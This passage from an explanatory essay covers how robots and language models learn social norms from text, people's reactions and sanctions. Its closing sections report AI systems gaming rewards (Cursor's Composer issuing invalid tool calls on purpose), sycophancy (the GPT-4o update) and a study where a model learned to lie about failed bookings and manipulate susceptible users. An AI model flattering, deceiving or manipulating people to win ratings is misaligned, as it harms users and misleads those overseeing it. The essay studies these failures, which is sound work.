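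The proof is about the choice and takes the beliefs, the labels and the ranking as given, but any of these could be wrong. In the earlier paper, the printed code for the brake failure numbers the ranking in reverse, so a controller applying the paper's own ordering to those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is presumably a mistake in the listing. A model checker could catch it, but only if whoever wrote the property to be proved had the order right.

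Dennis and colleagues also assume that the designer knows all the contexts and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. This seems fair for taxiing, take-off and landing, but for the office robot, whether the designer can know all the contexts is the point in dispute. They suggest that in an unknown context the place itself might supply a program specifying what counts as harm there, and they leave this to future work.

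More recent work allows for uncertainty about people. In *FormIDEAble* (2026), Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues consider a rescue robot that finds a fallen person during an evacuation. It can ask a nearby survivor to help, who may refuse, or call one of a few professional responders. The robot builds a small model of the situation and computes a strategy that solves

minimise E[cost] subject to P(goal reached and cost ≤ B) ≥ p

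or in words: keep the expected cost, such as time, as low as possible, among strategies that reach the required outcome within the limit B with probability at least p. The probability that a survivor will help comes from a trained predictor, and the design includes retraining it when its accuracy drops. The requirement stays constant throughout. This is a changing learner under a fixed rule, which is what the objection says is possible. In simulated evacuations the method forecast whether help would arrive in time with precision and recall of 93% or better. The simulations do not settle how errors in a retrained predictor would affect the guarantee, which Lestingi and colleagues list as an open problem.

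In one of their tests, a single survivor could go to only one of two victims, one of whom was a child. When the only requirement was to complete the rescue, the computed strategy was faster than random choice but did not reliably favour the child. When the researchers added priority for the child as a requirement, the strategy followed it, and the rescue took slightly longer. Most people would have taken that priority for granted, but the method guaranteed it only after someone had written it down. Engineers still write both the requirements and the models by hand.

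### Norms that language models learn from text

When Rolf, Crook and Steil wrote in 2018, a machine generally had no norm for a situation that nobody had programmed. They did not foresee machines that would start out with many norms no engineer had written. A language model is trained on text about queues, cash machines, theft and team sports, so a household robot controlled by one would almost certainly have the concept of possession.

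*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models know social norms. The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 American participants rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. Three models tested later in 2025 outperformed between 96% and 98.7% of the participants.

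The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were asked to guess the average while the people gave their own opinions. Still, an engineer who wanted a table of American manners would now get a better one by asking a model than by writing it alone. Some of the errors are odd, though. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7 while people rated it at 6.4, perhaps because people thought of prayer books. Strimling and colleagues found that different models' errors were correlated, so a second model would be a weak check on the first.

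Language models do less well at estimating how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models made societies look too similar, with the spread in their estimates between 43% and 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, averaging between 0.23 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey's pattern and 0 is no relation.

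Accuracy varied a lot with the behaviour. GPT-5 scored 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgar conduct, which would give models less to learn from about ordinary behaviour. This is a drawback for the office robot, whose problems are mostly about talking. Asking in the local language improved accuracy modestly. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

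The survey relied on volunteers, and in the average society 70% of them were students, so it is an imperfect measure. However, asking GPT-5 about students in particular barely improved the match. The tested models date from August 2025 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) also reports that the similarities between societies in the survey are much greater than the differences. A robot that relied on the general norms a model has learned would therefore behave tolerably in most places most of the time, and its mistakes would affect people whose norms are unusual.

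Even better data about people would leave a gap, because text mostly records how people should treat each other, and the norms for a machine may differ. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. Participants considered the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but their ratings of the possible divisions shifted when the model decided, so the tolerance around the norm did not fully carry over. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that openly available models also overpredicted onlookers' anger at norm violations by up to 27%. A robot that relied on such predictions would probably be too timid.

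Learning norms from text weakens the original argument considerably, because a machine may now have relevant norms for situations nobody programmed. But the norms a model has learned by the end of training are still a fixed set, though far larger than anyone could write by hand. Coverage is thinnest for norms that are local, unspoken or recent. For example, no amount of training text will show that the person in room 214 does not want company before ten.

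### New goals and changing norms

Rolf and Crook's proposed household robot can also acquire goals without instructions. It estimates how much future reward various states of the world would bring, including reward from people's reactions, and adopts the most promising state as a goal. A robot that has run out of chores might predict that a cake would make its owner happy and grateful, and so start baking. The robot evaluates an owner's instructions in the same way before adopting them. Ordinary planning programs create goals too, but only as steps towards a goal the designer chose, so these goals stay within the design.

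This kind of initiative easily goes wrong. The cake may use up flour that the owner was saving, or contain something a visitor is allergic to. In a worse case, the robot detects that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and sets out to silence the dog, perhaps by injuring or killing it.

Fixed norms handle some of these cases better than others. A prohibition on injuring animals would protect the dog whatever goal the robot had formed, and somebody could easily have included one. But no sensible list of prohibitions would mention taking the flour, and whether taking it matters depends on the household. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that rules of the kind Calinescu and colleagues describe specify how a system should respond to particular conditions and do not determine its overall objectives. A robot with a new objective may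 therefore never trigger any of them.

Norms also change while the machine is in service. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compares its survey with one from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, so relaxing every norm a little would not have kept a machine's norms up to date.

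A manufacturer could keep pace with norms that change over twenty years by sending out an update every year or two. The case for learning in operation is stronger within a single building, where norms can change within a month when a new team moves in or a manager who liked announcements retires. A manufacturer in another city certainly won't know which norm people expect during such a change. Haynes, Luck and colleagues point out in *Engineering the emergence of norms* that people themselves may not know whether others expect them to follow the old norm or the new one.

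### What a maker can fix

Before release, a maker can fix a few prohibitions that hold in nearly every setting, such as those on injuring people and taking their property. It can also fix the procedure by which the machine learns its other norms: which reactions count as evidence, how many people must object before a habit changes, and which norms feedback may never alter. Law offers a precedent. Haynes and colleagues describe the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a legal system improves on custom partly by having a "rule of change", which lays down how its other rules may be altered. A legislature can then change a speed limit by following an existing procedure.

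OpenAI has divided the work in a similar way for its language models, though for models that people instruct, not specifically for machines that learn in operation. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, separates rules that developers and users cannot override from defaults that they can change. When instructions don't cover a situation, the company expects the models to use judgment.

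The maker cannot specify in advance how close the machine should stand to people on a particular floor, which flour belongs to whom, or how much the new team minds being spoken to. Even when a prohibition is permanent, the machine must work out on the spot which actions would break it. Dennis and colleagues note that "do not harm people" can apply to an aircraft everywhere, but moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air and hit someone on the ground.

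## How a machine can learn from people's reactions

The maker of an office robot can build in a few prohibitions and a procedure for learning, but the robot has to learn most of its manners from the people in the office. In 2018, Rolf, Crook and Steil proposed a roadmap for how a machine might do this, consisting of a series of abilities that engineers could build one on top of another. They reported no experiments.

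### From social contact to relationships

The robot first has to detect *social contact*. Faces turned towards it and voices speaking to it can be signs of contact, but they can also come from posters and radios. A response that follows the robot's own action is better evidence. Suppose people at a desk look up in 20% of the ten-second periods when the robot does nothing, and in 70% of those that follow its "hello". The greeting probably accounts for the difference. A face on a poster would look the same whether or not the robot had spoken.

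The robot treats contact with people as a reward and the loss of contact as a penalty. If it startles people, they close doors and end conversations, and its update formula can use these events to improve its habits without anybody explaining what was rude. Rolf and Crook had already suggested that robots could learn, much as humans do, to avoid conduct that drives important people away. People react this way anyway, so nobody has to rate the robot's behaviour with "good" and "bad" buttons on a remote control.

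However, people also make contact with a robot when they disapprove of what it does. Someone shouting at the robot is facing it, speaking to it and responding promptly to what it has just done. A robot that counted only these signs would learn to provoke shouting, so it also has to tell friendly contact from hostile contact, which is harder than finding a face.

The roadmap next adds needs. A *social need* is an internal quantity that falls when the robot lacks contact and that enough contact can fully restore. Rolf and Crook's design has egocentric and social motives. The designer defines the egocentric ones in advance, such as avoiding damage, staying charged and exploring. The people the robot deals with shape the social ones, such as acceptance, empathy and obedience.

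The next step is language, which lets people say what bothered them and discuss things the robot hasn't done yet. The last step is memory of particular relationships. "Not now" means less from someone who says it to everyone than from someone who usually stops to chat. Memory also gives the robot more to lose by offending someone. A colleague who greets the robot every working day provides about 250 short conversations a year, and if one bad interruption puts an end to a tenth of them, the robot has lost 25 conversations to gain one.

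Hiolle built robots that form a bond with a caregiver and tested them in the laboratory and with people who had no special knowledge of them. The bonds affected how well the robots learned and how people perceived and treated them, and the results depended heavily on how responsive the human partner was. This suggests that the last step is feasible, although bonding with one attentive person is easier than maintaining acceptable relations with forty busy people.

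### Why a need differs from a reward

Suppose the robot has a parcel for someone in a meeting of nine people. If it goes in, the speaker stops to tell it to get out, which scores −5. The other eight people each have a short conversation with it, and each conversation scores +1. The total is 8 − 5 = +3. Waiting outside scores 0, so the robot goes in, and a larger meeting would make the total for going in even higher.

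The result changes if the robot's need for contact is satisfied after three conversations, because the other five are then worth nothing. The total becomes 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot waits. It would also wait with fifty people in the room, because contact can't be worth more than 3 to it on one occasion.

This still does not rule out any action. The need makes the total for barging into a meeting negative on most days, but the total can be positive. If the speaker is mild-mannered and the interruption subtracts only 2, the total is +1 and the robot goes in. The same happens after a long weekend in an empty building if the need has run so low that it takes six conversations to fill, since 6 − 5 is also +1.

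With a *strict constraint*, the robot instead discards every prohibited action, such as entering a room with a "meeting in progress" sign on the door, before it compares any totals. It then picks the best of the remaining actions, so it stays out of the room even if entering would have scored +3,000.

A very large penalty may not have the same effect as a strict constraint. Suppose that going in does grave harm once in a thousand times, and the penalty for this harm is 1,000. The expected penalty is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the robot's total falls from +3 to +2 and it still goes in. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would stop it in this case, but it would still go in if the meeting were crowded enough. The difficulty with a strict constraint is that it must refer to something the robot can check, such as the sign. A ban on any action with any chance of doing harm would prevent the robot from ever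 leaving its charging bay.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate found that a single reward number that depends only on the current step cannot express most tasks with several separate objectives. Vamplew and Foale (2021) argue that even where a single number does produce intelligent behaviour, building general-purpose AI on one brings unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct. They want designers to keep the objectives separate.

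### What Rolf tested later

Rolf went on to work on machines that keep their needs apart. In the version that Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, developed, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

value = −Σ exp(−(V − c))

or in words: every need contributes a penalty, which grows exponentially as the need goes unmet. V is the total reward for one need, and c is a priority that the designer sets. A need with a priority of 5 counts as unmet until its total reaches 5. Because the penalties grow so fast, a large surplus on one need can't make up for a serious shortage on another.

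The meeting shows how this works. Let the robot have one need for acceptance and another for contact, so that going in takes 5 from acceptance and adds 8 to contact. The first column of the table gives the totals for the two needs before the robot decides:

| Acceptance and contact beforehand | Priority of acceptance | Value of waiting | Value of going in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −2 | −148 | Waits |
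| 6 and −4 | 0 | −55 | −0.4 | Goes in |
| 6 and −4 | 6 | −56 | −148 | Waits |
| 6 and −5 | 6 | −149.4 | −148.5 | Goes in |

In the first row, simple addition would have given +3 for going in, but the robot's calculation favours waiting by a wide margin. In the second row, the robot has plenty of acceptance but little contact, so it goes in, giving up some acceptance to gain contact. Giving acceptance a high priority makes it wait, but a little more loneliness makes it go in again. A designer can use priorities to make the interruption as rare as they like, but not to rule it out.

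Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested the method on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of squares. Moving used up energy. Some squares restored the agent's energy or health and others damaged them, and the richest squares lay furthest from the start. The agent also needed novelty, which it got by visiting squares it had rarely seen. The grid was either small or large, and energy and health counted as either one need or two, which gave four set-ups. Each set-up ran ten times, for 100,000 steps per run.

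When the agent added up its rewards, it explored a lot, but its main need was in serious deficit for 44% to 97% of the steps, depending on the set-up. When it treated its needs separately, with a priority of 5 for energy and health, this fell to 1% to 10%, and it found the rich squares at least as reliably.

The adding agent might have done better with smaller rewards for novelty, but somebody would have had to find the right size for each environment. The 2021 paper had already criticised older methods for depending heavily on the exact reward values the designer picks. The results are good evidence that separate needs stop a machine from sacrificing one need to another. They provide very little evidence about manners, since the simulations contained no people and no need for contact.

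### What people mean by their reactions

People's reactions to a robot violate three assumptions about reward built into standard learning algorithms: that each reward evaluates what the robot has just done, that the same behaviour will earn the same reward later, and that no reaction means a reward of zero.

People often reward an action before the robot has done it. Someone may say "good" as the robot turns towards the side table, meaning "yes, put it there". A standard learner credits the action just before the word, which may have been waiting beside the person. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot used the reward signal to guide its next action as well as to judge its last one. When they changed the learner to accept guidance, it did significantly better on several measures in a second study.

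People also stop praising good behaviour once they are used to it. For example, praise may have raised the robot's estimate for waiting silently in the doorway to 0.5. After a few weeks people take the habit for granted and say nothing, which the robot records as 0. With a step size of 0.1, ten deliveries without praise lower the estimate to 0.17. If the estimate for speaking up is 0.2, the robot goes back to speaking up and drops a habit that everyone liked.

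One remedy is to treat a reaction as a comparison with the robot's usual conduct, so that +1 means "better than usual" and silence means "as usual". The robot then adds a tenth of the reaction to its estimate, and silence leaves the estimate unchanged. This preserves good habits after people stop mentioning them, but it also preserves bad habits that nobody mentions.

Silence is difficult because it means different things from different people. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, some trainers use silence to tell the learner that it was right and others to tell it that it was wrong. Suppose one manager praises eight good deliveries in ten and lets nine bad ones in ten pass without a word. Another corrects eight bad deliveries in ten and says nothing about nine good ones in ten. If a delivery is as likely to be good as bad, and the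 manager says nothing, the chance that it was good is

- 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18% with the manager who praises
- 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82% with the manager who corrects.

A robot that scores both silences as zero throws away most of this information. The paper's two algorithms treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on what the trainer is trying to teach and how that trainer teaches. Interpreting silence correctly can make learning significantly faster. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work, which treated feedback as a number for the machine to maximise.

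The robot can work out what a manager's silence means by noting what the manager does after clearly good or clearly bad deliveries. But the people in these studies were trying to teach, whereas an office worker who says nothing may not have looked up from the screen. The robot needs to allow for this before it interprets the silence.

Thomaz (2006) also found that people use praise and blame asymmetrically, and that they quickly form an idea of how the learner works from its behaviour. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) reports follow-up studies with 200 people and a robot called Leonardo. Learning could be more efficient and more robust when the machine interpreted praise and blame differently. For example, a robot might take praise as a reason to carry on and blame as a reason to undo what it has just done, where possible. People also gave different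 instruction when they could see more of how the machine was learning, and this helped it learn. An office robot could apply this simply by saying "I'll leave it on the table next time" and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

More recent work tries to use reactions that people don't intend as feedback. A researcher interviewed by Robohub gives the example of a person who takes an object from a robot and silently moves it to one side, which probably means the robot handed over the wrong thing. People give such cues without effort, but the cues need interpretation, since someone who scratches their head may be puzzled by the robot or may have an itch. Candon is investigating how robots can combine these cues with explicit feedback (*Towards Better Robot Learners*, 2025). She points out that the way people want to work with a robot can change even within one interaction, so a robot may correctly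 learn a person's wishes and be wrong about them half an hour later.

Products that learn from reactions on a large scale have an easier task than a machine in an office corridor, where people's reactions are usually less clear. Cursor, for example, retrains its coding model on users' responses to pieces of code, which users either keep or don't.

### Harm that a machine must not learn by trial

Trial and error is a reasonable way for a machine to learn how close to stand, but not to learn about serious harm. The office robot changed its habit of speaking up after four irritated answers. Nobody would accept four crushed feet while it learned to be careful with its wheels. Even with a bigger penalty, it would have to crush one foot before it learned.

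Rare harms are a still worse problem, because until the harm happens, people's reactions favour the behaviour that causes it. Suppose that parking across the fire exit saves the robot a minute each time but leads to serious harm once in 1,000 times. After parking there 500 times, the robot has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of having seen no harm, in which case it will rate parking there highly.

People can avoid this problem by using language, because they can talk about acts that nobody has committed. Someone can tell the robot on its first morning, "never park across the fire exit, even for a minute". Such instruction can also convey more than a yes or no. Malle and colleagues note that a newcomer can learn how widely people follow a norm from a sentence such as "everybody here is making a donation", and how much people care about it from the speaker's choice of words.

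The robot can also ask people directly. Malle and colleagues suggest that a machine about to pursue an unfamiliar goal should check it against the norms for the setting and ask for clarification if nothing matches. They compare this with travellers asking locals how things are done. A robot that runs on a language model can already ask such questions and understand the answers.

However, the robot must not treat an instruction as just another reaction when it updates its estimates. If its estimate for parking across the exit is 0.5 and it records "never park there" as a reward of −1, the estimate drops to 0.35, which is still above zero, so the robot may well park there again the next day. The instruction has to become a constraint, or at least a norm with a value near 0 in Malle and colleagues' scheme.

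A machine can also learn about acts from stories, without trying them itself. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a method in which designers train a model on examples of good and bad conduct, such as children's stories, and then use it to steer a reinforcement learner towards behaviour that follows the norms. However, a machine trained on stories from ten or twenty years ago may learn parenting norms that people have since given up.

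Instruction has limits as well. Somebody has to think of the act beforehand, or the robot has to recognise that it should ask. The robot must then recognise when a warning applies to what it is about to do. For example, a robot told not to block the exit must recognise that leaving a trolley there would also block it. People may also say that they wouldn't mind something and then find that they do. Questions also try people's patience, which the robot is trying to avoid, because asking whether it may interrupt is itself an interruption.

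### Learning norms from sanctions

When a group punishes harmful conduct, its members can learn to avoid the harm without suffering or understanding it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives a human example. Some groups in Latin America add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but most people who follow the custom can explain it only as tradition.

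Köster and colleagues built a simulation of this kind of problem. Eight learners at a time, drawn from populations of twelve, gathered berries on a grid in rounds of 1,000 steps. Each berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which every berry the learner ate was worth only 1 point. By then the learner had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to tell which one had poisoned it.

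The agents could also fire a punishing beam at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations there was a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour. An agent that then hit the offender received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Only populations with a taboo learned to avoid the poison, because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects and cancelled the reward from nearly nine berries. The agents first stopped punishing the innocent, then became better at punishing the guilty, and only after that began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Complying wasn't worth learning until enforcement had become reliable. If the same is true in an office, a robot will learn slowly from colleagues who object to being interrupted only on some days.

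In a third group of populations, Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". At first these populations had more offences and more punishments, but later their agents ate fewer forbidden berries and avoided the poison better than agents with only the useful taboo. They also earned more as a group in the middle of training, though not by the end. Köster and colleagues think the extra rule gave the agents more practice at punishing the right targets. Some populations with only the useful taboo fell back into hitting everybody, but none with the silly rule did.

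The experiment simplified the problem by supplying the taboo, marking every offender without error and rewarding the agents for punishing offenders. It therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce and obey an existing rule, but not how they would find out what the rule is.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish what another agent had been doing. The agent received a bonus for punishing conduct that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. Whatever the group happened to punish became the norm, without any rule from outside.

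In one game, sixteen agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. The agents therefore did best by all planting the same colour, but half of them got double reward from red and the other half from green. In the other game, apples grew only if the agents concentrated on clearing one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, agents could also gain by eating while others did the work.

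Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour or a kind of pollution more often than groups without it, and earned more on average even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished at least as much, and more in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from punishing different things.

The norms were not always good. Groups with the classifier amplified whatever pattern appeared early, so they could settle on blue berries if the agents happened to plant a lot of them at the start. No agent preferred blue to either of the other colours, yet the group kept punishing those who planted something else.

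The agents learned best when all of them could see every punishment. When each agent learned only from the punishments it had seen for itself, the group did less well, but still better than a group without classifiers. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a shared database in which human drivers and self-driving cars record whom they have honked at, so that a car could adapt to the customs of a new city. A fleet of office robots could pool complaints in the same way, as long as they recorded which office each complaint came from.

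The simulation counts every missed opportunity to punish as approval. This is safe when designers build all the agents alike, but among people it repeats the mistake of giving every silence the same meaning. The informal rules about how to punish also vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, which calls these rules "metanorms". A raised eyebrow in one office may be as severe as a formal complaint in another, so a robot that moves between them has to learn how severe each reaction is in each office, as well as the norms themselves.

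What people say also helps a machine learn. *Punish and Voice* compared three versions of a game in which people decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Players could punish each other, send messages about what people ought to do, or do both. Punishment raised cooperation when combined with a stated norm. The paper tested whether the norm's prominence could explain this result by simulating players whose choices depended partly on it. The robot can learn more from "get out, we're in a meeting" than from a glare, because the words indicate which part of its conduct was wrong.

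One result from Vinitsky and colleagues poses a problem for machines that are meant to keep learning. They stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, while the agents' behaviour continued to change. When they let the classifiers learn throughout, the group's rewards rose sharply at first, then fell quickly. They could not establish why. Perhaps agents that had begun to cooperate were still punished by accident, and the classifiers learned to label cooperation as an offence. Or perhaps, once an offence had died out, the classifiers had no new examples of it and stopped labelling it as one.

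An office also could not provide training on this scale. At one step a second, 50 million steps would take about nineteen months without a break, and a delivery robot might get a few dozen reactions a day. The robot would have to start with a large stock of norms, as a language model does, and use people's reactions to correct them.

Rolf and Crook accept that a machine built to their design could pick up a group's faults along with its norms. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and conclude that a robot with a human-like need for acceptance might fail in human-like ways. They argue that people might have to live with these failings if somebody built such robots, but they do not argue that anyone should. Language models that learned to please their users have since shown a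 milder form of the problem.

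## When people's approval teaches the wrong behaviour

A machine can learn the wrong behaviour from people's approval even when nobody means any harm and the learning works as designed. The machine receives only a person's *reaction*, such as a word, a rating or a closed door, which may not match their *approval*, meaning what they think of the machine's conduct. Even if one person approves of the conduct, it may not be acceptable to everyone it affects.

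Suppose the office robot gets a thumbs-up button, and each press counts as +1. By trial and error, it learns to stand in the doorway until somebody presses it. People press the button to get rid of the robot, so it receives the reaction without the approval. Now suppose the robot also learns to push ahead at the lift when it carries the manager's parcels. The manager likes the speed and presses the button sincerely, while five people left waiting each mind it at −0.5. The total for everyone is 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, but the robot's reward is +1, because the people at the lift have no button. (A service agent that learns to give refunds because customers like them makes the same mistake at the shop's expense.)

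Cursor's coding model Composer, which learns from users' responses every few hours, has twice learned to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. At first, Cursor left examples with invalid *tool calls* (requests to read a file or run a command) out of the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures, and it changed the reward for edits after its monitoring showed that Composer was editing less.

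Jackson and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that real users want their code to work and will complain when a model cheats, so each trick exposes a fault in the reward. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. This is a fair point about tricks that annoy the user, but it offers no protection against behaviour that pleases the user and harms other people.

Flattery, usually called *sycophancy*, is a well-studied case. It means agreeing with people or praising them when the situation calls for something else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

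The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who got the flattering model were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Yet people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again.

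The user's approval in this study was sincere, but the person who went without an apology could not give a rating. However, all the participants were in the United States. In the live chats, the researchers also had only the user's account, so some users may not have owed an apology.

### What Tay learned from its users

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day, Tay was posting racist tweets, and Microsoft soon suspended it. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked.

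The evidence that Tay learned bigotry from the public is thinner than its reputation suggests. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, while others were Tay's own. Microsoft did not disclose the flaw. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, presents as fact that the repetitions skewed Tay's data until it used the same language unprompted with innocent users. That may well be right, but it goes beyond what Microsoft disclosed in 2016.

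A program that repeats phrases on request can have a constant decision rule, as a thermostat does, so Tay learned in operation only if one user's insults changed its answers to another. Even then, it would have been copying people's words rather than learning from their approval, which makes it a poor example of a machine that went wrong by trying to be liked. Tay better illustrates how the people who teach a machine can differ from the people it affects. A small group chose to spend the day talking to Tay, but people outside that group also had to read what it wrote.

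### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 went wrong without any attack. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings may have made a model more flattering. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

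A system can learn to flatter without anybody deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from that explanation how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

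People at OpenAI decided to release that version, so it was a developer's update rather than learning during operation. But a machine that adjusts itself to ratings while in use would receive the same kind of signal, and fewer people would be able to object.

A pre-release trial that measures whether users like a model is a weak check on one that has learned to please them, because the same weakness in the ratings affects both the training and the trial. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, it released the update because of the users' response.

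Language models can also learn to flatter before they are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small language models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models were first trained to predict text, then to imitate example answers. After these two stages, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

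Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with Yang and colleagues, who found that models trained only to predict text often abandon correct answers under pressure. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao and colleagues report that such models rarely drop a stated answer when a user objects. Models at that stage are awkward to test in conversation, which may explain some of the difference. Yao and colleagues did find the habit of giving in to objections in every model that had gone through later training. A language model in an office robot would therefore probably begin work with a tendency to agree, before anyone in the office had rewarded it for agreeing.

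### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when user ratings are the whole reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

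They did this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The model's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
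- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

The booking case separates reaction from approval most clearly, because a user who knew about the failure would not have given a good rating.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending theft. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that those users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with the rest.

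A little arithmetic explains why so few are enough. Suppose a susceptible user rates harmful encouragement at 9 and proper advice at 5, while other users rate them at 2 and 8. The average ratings are then

- 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94 for proper advice to everyone
- 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 for harmful encouragement to everyone
- 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 for harmful encouragement to susceptible users only.

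Targeting the susceptible users gives the highest average however few of them there are, as long as the model can recognise them. This was easy in the main experiment, because the model received notes on each user's character, and those on susceptible users implied gullibility. The model learned to target susceptible users even faster when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue.

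In another version, conversations with both kinds of user began the same way, so the model had to tell the users apart by their replies. After training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. With the ratings above, harmful encouragement has the higher expected rating when there is more than a 60% chance that a user is susceptible, which explains why the model would also harm some people who only seemed susceptible.

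The harmful behaviour was hard to detect because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

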